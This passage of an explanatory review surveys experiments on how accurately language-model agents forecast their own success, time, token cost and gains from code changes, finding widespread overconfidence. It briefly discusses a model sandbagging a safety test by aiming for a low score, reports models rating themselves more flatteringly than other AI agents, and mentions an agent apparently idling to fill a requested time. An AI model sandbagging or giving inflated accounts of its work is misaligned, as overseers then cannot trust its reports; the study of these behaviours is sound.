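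Generally pessimistic estimates can also cancel or outweigh the effect of selection. Choosing the plan with the shortest estimated time would by itself lead an agent to finish later than forecast, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that their agents mostly finished sooner. Selection could not have caused that error, so it must come from how the models estimate time.

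## Experiments that ask models for their chance of success

The optimizer's curse cannot affect a forecast about a single task that the model will do regardless. Researchers test whether models still overestimate themselves in this case by asking a model for its probability of success, having it do the task, and scoring the result with tests it does not control. This external scoring lets the experiments measure overconfidence that may not show up in the model's own records.

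### Coding exercises and one-dollar contracts

Barkan and colleagues published three such experiments in December 2025. In the first, they showed models 1,140 Python exercises from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and asked how likely the model was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models wrote their solutions separately from these estimates. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the exercise first and then report its confidence in the finished solution.

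All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rates, though most were better than chance at telling the exercises they could solve from the ones they couldn't. More capable models did not generally forecast better, except that the Claude models' overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose. Most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at telling the two kinds of exercise apart, as measured by AUROC.

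The second experiment tested whether models learn from failures that cost money. Each model received nine contract offers in a row. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it submitted code, found out whether the code passed, and gained or lost a dollar. The full history stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

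The researchers drew the contracts from 271 exercises that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A series of nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, has 2⁹ = 512 possible orders. Each model went through all 512, so half the contracts it saw were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

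At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Even so, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end than at the start. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly zero.

Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at ranking the contracts, but a model can earn more with the same ranking by being more selective. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.90, or 2.5 cents per contract. If it requires a higher chance of success and accepts only 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents per contract.

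### Rational decisions from inflated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models based their decisions on the probabilities they stated. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time and looked in each group for a forecast cut-off above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions.

The cut-offs also show how the models traded gains against losses. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If *w* is the model's current profit, *u*(*w*) the value it places on that profit and *p_T* the cut-off, then

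$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Starting from *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, the researchers worked out the remaining values one dollar at a time. For every model, more money was always worth more, as rational choice requires. All the models were also risk averse. A model that maximized average profit would use a cut-off of 50%. With a hypothetical cut-off of 70%, losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much as winning one.

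The decisions were therefore approximately rational given the forecasts, but the forecasts were wrong. Risk aversion partly compensated for their errors. A model that accepts contracts only when it forecasts at least a 70% chance of success, and whose forecasts are 20 points too high, accepts the same contracts as a risk-neutral model with accurate forecasts. Good decisions are weak evidence of good forecasts, and correcting only the forecasts could make such a model too cautious.

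Barkan and colleagues also argue that to hide its ability on a safety test by aiming for a particular low score, a model would need to know which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, and evaluators could probably notice.

### Forecasts during longer work

The third experiment used longer tasks, 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Five OpenAI and five Claude models forecast their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

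For most models, forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the final forecast was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures. The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC, a measure of this separation. Their confidence then gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted answer.

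Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. This matters because the first two experiments excluded hidden reasoning, which might have fixed the problem there.

Kaddour and colleagues reported a similar experiment in February 2026 with newer models and harder tasks. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Separate agents running the same model then gave forecasts from the untouched repository, from the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and from the finished patch. The forecasting agents could read files but were not allowed to run code, to keep them from seeing the tests.

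| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the work | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% of the work | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% of the work | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

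The forecasts were mostly wrong by being too optimistic. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and none of the three models did better than that with forecasts made before the work or with forecasts made from the finished patch.

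Models' forecasts of success fell as they worked, an effect the researchers call "cold feet". The drop gave almost no information about the outcome, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. For Claude, the average drop was 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, so an operator who stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

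Claude's average forecast then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch. Claude may have been judging how complete the work looked rather than how likely it was to be correct. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models, by contrast, became more confident during the work. This difference may arise because those models were judging their own ongoing work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to read the record. The models and benchmarks also differed, so nobody can yet say which of these factors matters.

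The reviews were poor at sorting good patches from bad ones. The AUROC figures below come with 95% intervals where the researchers gave them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Review that looks for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

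For all three models, the forecast made before any code existed was at least as good as the review of the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The evidence that the earlier forecast is better is thin, however. With 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini, the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the earlier forecast would come out ahead in all three comparisons by chance one time in eight. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, since gaps of 34 to 55 points are far too large to be sampling noise.

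### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The reviewer in the last row of the table was instead told to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability. One failed patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

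Across all tasks, the new instructions reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Reviews with these instructions took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents each, up from 23.

When most tasks fail, a prompt can lower the ECE just by lowering all of the reviewer's forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far forecasts fell on good and bad patches. GPT's forecasts fell 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so its search for faults barely helped it distinguish between them. Gemini's fell 5 and 18 points, and Claude's fell 8 and 16. Those two reviewers do seem to have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

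For GPT, the researchers also tried Platt scaling, which recalibrates forecasts by fitting an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to known outcomes. It reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. But because the AUROC was only 0.58, the corrected forecasts mostly stay close to the 35% success rate and are little help in deciding which patches to reject.

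Favoritism toward their own work cannot be the main cause of the models' overconfidence. When the researchers swapped patches between GPT and Gemini on 25 tasks, both models were overconfident about both sets. Both also rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave them an average chance of success of 74%, against 51% for Gemini's, and Gemini gave them 91%, against 72% for its own. Some preference for GPT's patches is justified, because they succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks. The swap does not rule out shared error, because two models from different companies can overrate the same wrong patch.

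### How much the difficulty of the tasks explains

SWE-bench Pro is a hard benchmark, and hard tasks leave much more room for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. A common explanation is that confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A forecaster whose estimates stay near 70% while the success rate ranges from 20% to 95% will look overconfident on the hardest tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

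Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this effect in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study (they committed to their analyses in advance). The models, from 2024 and 2025, answered questions rather than acting as agents. Across all the question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

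Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability for each guess. Models were 34.2% confident on average with a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident with a margin of 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

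These two results allow a rough estimate of how much difficulty alone would contribute to the coding agents' overconfidence. Between them, the true probability rose by 82.4 points and confidence by only 46.3, or 0.56 points of confidence for each point of success. On a straight line through the two results, models with true success rates of 35%, 27% and 22% would state about 48%, 44% and 41%. At those success rates, Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers stated 73%, 61% and 77%. If their confidence responded to difficulty as it did in LifeEval, difficulty would account for a third to a half of their overconfidence. The tasks and models differ so much that this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

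Other results also suggest that difficulty explains only part of the gap. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, exactly half the tasks were solvable, and the forecasts were still too high. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares advance forecasts on two benchmarks of work in a computer terminal. On the easier one, overconfidence was 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, it was 15, 24 and 41. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. Overconfidence varied far more between models than between benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of difficulty, because a task that is manageable for a large model may be very hard for a small one.

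Difficulty cannot explain weak discrimination in the same way, because AUROC ignores the forecasts' average level. The mix of tasks can still matter. If every task has the same 30% chance of success, forecasts made in advance have little basis for telling successes from failures. But once a patch exists, whether it passes the tests is already determined, so a reviewer that understood the code could approach an AUROC of 1 on a benchmark of any difficulty. The ordinary reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

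When tasks vary widely in difficulty, a model can get a high AUROC just by recognizing the hard ones. Hathidara tested a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, before any training in forecasting. The agent's confidence separated different tasks with an AUROC of 0.884, but separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.651. A rule based only on the number of steps the agent had taken scored 0.750.

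Models differ considerably in how well their confidence reflects difficulty they can see. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% against a true rate of 53%, while GPT-o3's averaged 54% against a true rate of 54%. Reasoning helped much more here than Barkan and colleagues found, probably because a model can work out the odds from the age and margin in a LifeEval question, while a software repository doesn't give the odds that a repair will fail.

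### What models learn from doing the task

Students who expect to do well in an exam often lower their estimate after taking it. Trent Cash and colleagues tested whether chatbots do the same in a 2025 study in *Memory & Cognition*, described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Over two years, they asked people and successive versions of four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football games and Oscar winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after.

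People and chatbots were both overconfident before the tasks. Afterwards, people partly corrected their estimates. In Cash's illustration, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would then guess that they had got 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

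Neither the chatbots nor the people could check whether their answers were right, but the people noticed something about how the task had gone. An agent with tools can often get more evidence than that. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that the kind of evidence a tool returns matters. They compared a model answering from memory, the same model with a tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool. On questions that all three got wrong, they measured each one's average confidence in its answer.

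Confidence in wrong answers rose with web-style search and fell with a code interpreter. On one set of factual questions, it rose from 0.88 from memory to 0.90 with search and 0.95 after training. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 0.97 to 0.92 with the interpreter and 0.87 after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search returning noisy text, some of which will seem to support almost any answer, whereas code either runs and gives a result or fails.

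The contrast between search and the code interpreter comes from a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The two tools were also tested on different questions, so the difference could partly come from comparing trivia with mathematics. Looking only at wrong answers also leaves out the improvement in accuracy with search, from 15.5% to 43.1% on the factual questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy may well have shrunk, even though the model was more confident in its remaining wrong answers. With the code interpreter, confidence in wrong answers was still high, at 0.87.

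Barkan and colleagues' coding agents could run commands and Python code throughout, but the Sonnet models still grew more overconfident. Running a program won't expose a misread requirement if the agent's own checks are based on the same misreading.

### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

Asking an agent about its own chances would make most sense if it had information about itself that an outsider lacks. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models from six laboratories for such information. They used nine evaluations, most of them about conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. One, called Capability, measured how well a model does in different academic subjects. For each evaluation, they measured how a model's behavior varied between situations, asked the model to predict this variation, and calculated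 the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model predicted exactly which situations raise or lower the rate of the measured behavior.

When models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. The researchers then asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and those answers predicted each model's behavior just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' answers about themselves did better, at 0.35, although averaging has an advantage because it removes noise. In the most direct test, each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models. If models were using private knowledge about themselves, the first figure should be clearly higher than the second.

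Frontier models did no better than small ones when reporting on themselves, though the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly made its predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but such a bias would produce the kind of overconfidence that the coding experiments found.

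The capability evaluation is the closest to forecasting success. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, which left little for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. A model's predictions correlated with its results at 0.06 when it saw only a description and at 0.43 when it saw the questions. The average results of the other models, which anyone can look up without querying the model, correlated with its results at 0.83.

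If all models base their forecasts on the same assumptions, a second opinion from a different company's model will often repeat the first one's mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' data fit this. Before starting work, all three of their models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. When instructed to look for bugs in finished patches, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those unanimous predictions were right.

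In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether training on a given dataset would make a model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or more sycophantic. In one part of the study, the models to be trained made the forecasts themselves. Their AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Frontier models forecasting for other models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The models that forecast for themselves were weaker than the frontier models, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, they may just have been bad at forecasting in general. A simple statistical model that combined another model's reading of the data with base rates reached 0.801.

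Neither study proves that models lack self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's models saw only the opening situation of the longer agent tasks, which may be too little to predict from, and Chen and colleagues asked about a future version of the model. But there is little evidence for relying on an agent's forecast on the grounds that the agent knows itself best.

### Models of late 2026

Results from models released later in 2026 mostly show the same overconfidence, with at least one clear exception. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) covers eight models controlling agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly every task. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, which made the forecasts more accurate, but even the last ones were too high. Their judgments of the finished work were more accurate than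 their forecasts, but their confidence in those judgments also rose, leaving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 to 0.35.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent submitted a model for predicting financial returns and stated the probability that it would beat a simple historical average over 360 months of held-out data. When agents running on Opus concluded that their model would win, they gave it an average chance of 59%, but these models won 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen3-32B. Knowing the stated probability as well as the yes-or-no conclusion improved the Brier score of a prediction by at most 0.005, so whether an agent said 55% or 85% made almost no difference to how well its result could be predicted.

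GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). On 46 terminal tasks, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.186 before any adjustment, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.192, which means they differed from actual success rates by about 19 percentage points on average. That is still a large gap for someone deciding which tasks to hand over.

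In an appendix, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and often estimated about 80% regardless of the real score. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, several times estimating scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. It usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, and estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

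Those two runs look like examples of the hard-easy effect, since a score of 99.5% leaves almost no room to overestimate. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers asked the older models for a score in the same turn as the work and the newer ones in a separate turn. The result still shows that an agent's self-assessments can be too low, and that subtracting a standard 20 points from every agent's forecast will sometimes make the forecast less accurate.

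### Guessing instead of abstaining

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, has tested some of the newest models on a related skill, declining to answer when they don't know. Its AA-Omniscience test, launched in November 2025, is a set of difficult factual questions. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores zero, the same stakes as in Barkan and colleagues' contracts. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced part of the question set in October 2026, so newer rates are not directly comparable with older ones.

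In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), which means that when the model did not produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it abstained. In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the firm's leaderboard is only 4% at medium effort.

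A model can know a lot and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The guessing rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that gets 75% right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives wrong answers to 15% of all questions. A model that gets 40% right and guesses on only 20% of the rest knows far less but gives wrong answers to nearly as many, 12%.

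A high hallucination rate doesn't prove overconfidence either. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A calibrated model with a 60% chance on every question should therefore answer all of them, and its hallucination rate would be 100%. To measure overconfidence, the firm would also have to ask for a probability with each answer. Gemini's low rates are still a striking change from Gemini 3 Pro, which gave an average forecast of 99% before tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment less than a year earlier. However, that experiment tested coding, while the firm's test covers factual questions.

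## Experiments that ask for time, cost or expected improvement

When researchers ask for a quantity instead of a probability of success, some forecasts are too high and others too low. In experiments published in 2026, agents overestimated how long tasks would take but underestimated how many more tokens they would need. Models underestimated the gains from the most effective changes to machine-learning code, yet they forecast gains for research agents that made no further progress. A general tendency toward optimism can't explain all of these errors, and a single correction won't fix them.

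### How long a task will take

In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported time forecasts for 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. They asked each agent how many minutes it would need for a task, then gave that task to a fresh session of the same agent with no time limit. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex.

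| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Typical error factor, in either direction | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

In the last two rows, the typical error factor measures how far forecasts miss in either direction, and the average ratio measures whether they are too long or too short overall. If an agent forecasts 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and 10 minutes for a 30-minute task, its typical error factor is 3, but its average ratio is 1 because the two errors cancel out. Both rows use geometric means, so a forecast three times too long counts as much as one three times too short.

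The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to how long tasks took. When one task took twice as long as another, Fable's and Sol's forecasts were typically about 1.9 times as long, and Astra's about 2.2 times. Sol's extra error is therefore mostly a steady overestimate, which is easy to correct by dividing every forecast by three. If the errors are roughly lognormal, this would reduce Sol's typical error factor from 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. That is still a large error. A task with a corrected forecast of 15 minutes would take between 6 and 39 minutes a little over half the time.

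Setting how long Astra should work is a more reliable way to know when it will finish than asking it for a forecast. When told how long to work, Astra missed the requested time by a typical factor of 1.18. Fable missed by a typical factor of 2.9, which was no better than its forecasts. Astra did not always work for the full time, however. In 14 of 158 runs with readable transcripts, it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept.

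Slightly older models barely adjusted their forecasts to the task. In a preliminary study, agents had to rebuild programs for ProgramBench, and both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually forecast roughly an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. Opus 4.8 was more accurate only because its usual forecast happened to match its usual time. On the tasks it finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

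Overestimates can be larger on very short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing a short function or a summary. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. The paper's headline result, that estimates were 4 to 7 times too long, therefore describes only the two larger models.

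Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, which often differed in length by a factor of two or more. The next test included 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder took less time, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. This suggests that GPT-5 judges time by how hard a task looks. Garikaparthi picked these pairs to be misleading, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5 is usually bad at ordering tasks.

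In a small test of six multi-step tasks with tools, time forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o said afterwards that it had spent 30 seconds on tasks that had taken ten minutes. On the short tasks, however, it had overestimated its time both before and after doing them.

### Why agents reverse the planning fallacy

The students in Buehler and colleagues' study finished late because they neglected how long similar work had taken them before. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about how long work takes people, but as Garikaparthi points out, they can't observe their own speed, which also depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are.

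Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found signs that models account for being faster than people. They asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you" and how long it would take "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times longer than those for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but both expected to be roughly ten times faster on long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human. The models may therefore start from human durations and adjust too little, but the experiments don't prove this.

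Another explanation is that the timer stops when the agent decides to stop, whether or not the work is correct. On ProgramBench, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes regardless of the task and scored 82% on average. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. A forecast of an hour could be a fair estimate of how long a task needs and still be twice as long as Sol's run. An agent that overrates its own work will tend to stop too soon, so overconfidence about success could make time forecasts look too long. Comparing forecasts with actual times only for solved tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

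### How much budget remains

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction when they asked agents how much more of a resource they would need. They first recorded an agent's complete run. Then they showed the same model the run up to each step, along with the resources used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need or say that success was impossible. Because they asked after the run, the tokens spent on forecasting didn't count toward its measured resource use.

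The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, research questions that need several searches, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a simulated manufacturing business. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their predicted ranges were also too narrow or in the wrong place. On software repairs that eventually succeeded, GPT-5.2 Instant did best, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost only 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% for Qwen3-235B.

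On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their forecasts of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping each run at the model's first prediction that success was impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

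The cost forecasts probably differed from the time forecasts because the agents had different information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents had to guess their own speed before starting. Lin and colleagues' agents could see how many tokens each step had used, so their main uncertainty was how many more steps they needed. An agent that expects its current approach to work will leave out the cost of failed attempts and repairs, so the underestimates of cost may come from the same overconfidence that affects forecasts of success. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that weaker models, which had more failures ahead of them, were more optimistic about the remaining cost. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

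Forecasts of token use made before the work starts are not very informative either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested coding agents that could inspect the programming environment before forecasting. Their forecasts captured coarse trends but correlated weakly to moderately with actual use. Most of the cost came from text the agents read rather than wrote, so the size of the finished patch is a poor guide to the total cost.

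Lin and colleagues' simulation of a manufacturer is the closest of these tests to a business forecast. Over 24 simulated weeks, the agent makes goods, manages stock and borrows money. The researchers asked whether a run could still reach a given amount of cash within limits on time, storage and spending, and chose the targets so that half were reachable. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages a model's score for identifying reachable targets and its score for identifying unreachable ones. A forecaster who always answers "reachable" gets 33.3%.

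At the first decision, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored exactly 33.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42%. Averaged over all decisions, the five models scored between 61% and 67%, so they learned from watching the business. Their forecasts of storage use mostly beat a simple extrapolation from use so far, but their forecasts of spending often did not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tasks also include running a simulated company, but they asked only how long that work would take. Neither study scored forecasts of revenue or growth, where small errors compound over time.

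### How much a change will gain

In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested forecasts of improvement on 288 changes to machine-learning programs for eight past Kaggle competitions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed and implemented 96 of the changes. The researchers asked for a better score in half of the cases and for changes that looked reasonable but would worsen the score in the other half, so that the outcomes would include both gains and losses. Five models then forecast the new scores. After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable answers, 269 changes remained. To combine competitions with different metrics, they measured every change in score in standard deviations (σ) of the actual score changes on the same task.

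| Forecasting model | R² | Correct direction | Forecast change per 1σ of actual change (slope) | Actual change per 1σ of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

An R² of 0.49 means that the actual outcomes account for about half of the variation in Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts. By the √R² rule, choosing its top-ranked idea would achieve on average 70% of the gain from the best available idea, compared with 36% for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5's forecasts are good enough to help decide which experiments to run first.

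All the slopes are below 1, so the models understated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Claude Opus 5.5 had forecast a gain of about 1.2σ on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will underestimate exceptional effects if it has limited information, because it cannot tell in advance which ideas will have them. The underestimates therefore do not mean that someone using Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts should adjust them upward.

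The last column of the table shows what a user of the forecasts needs to know, which is how large the actual change tends to be for a given forecast. It follows from the published figures because, for any set of forecasts and outcomes, the two slopes multiply to R²:

$$\text{slope of forecasts on outcomes} \times \text{slope of outcomes on forecasts} = R^2$$

For Claude Opus 5.5, the second slope is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when it forecasts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain is on average about 0.8σ. All five models' forecasts are too large on average for changes that the model expects to be large, and the remedy is to shrink them, as with the optimizer's curse. This is consistent with the forecasts being too small on average for changes that turn out to be large.

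The models were better at forecasting the direction of a change than its size. Most of the changes were small, and excluding those under a quarter of a standard deviation improved every model's accuracy on direction. Some errors were still large. For example, Astra proposed much stronger regularization for a program that identifies dog breeds and expected it to lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 also forecast a drop, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00 standard deviation.

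Proposing an improvement is a kind of forecast. When the researchers asked for changes that would raise the score, 88% of Fable's suggestions did, compared with only 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. An automated researcher that relied on Kimi K3's suggestions without testing them would lower the score almost as often as it raised it.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favor their own ideas. For each idea, they compared the proposer's forecast with the other four models' forecasts, after adjusting for how high or low each model usually forecast. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than the other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. This agrees with the experiment in which GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed each other's patches and were overconfident about both sets.

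Comparing the five models with each other would not reveal optimism that they all share, but the forecasts showed little general optimism. The fitted lines passed close to zero, so forecasts for changes with no effect were not consistently positive or negative. This may be partly because the models were told in the prompt that changes sometimes worsen the score or do nothing, and because half of the proposals were meant to fail. Forecasts could be less balanced in a working research loop, where every proposal comes with a reason to expect an improvement.

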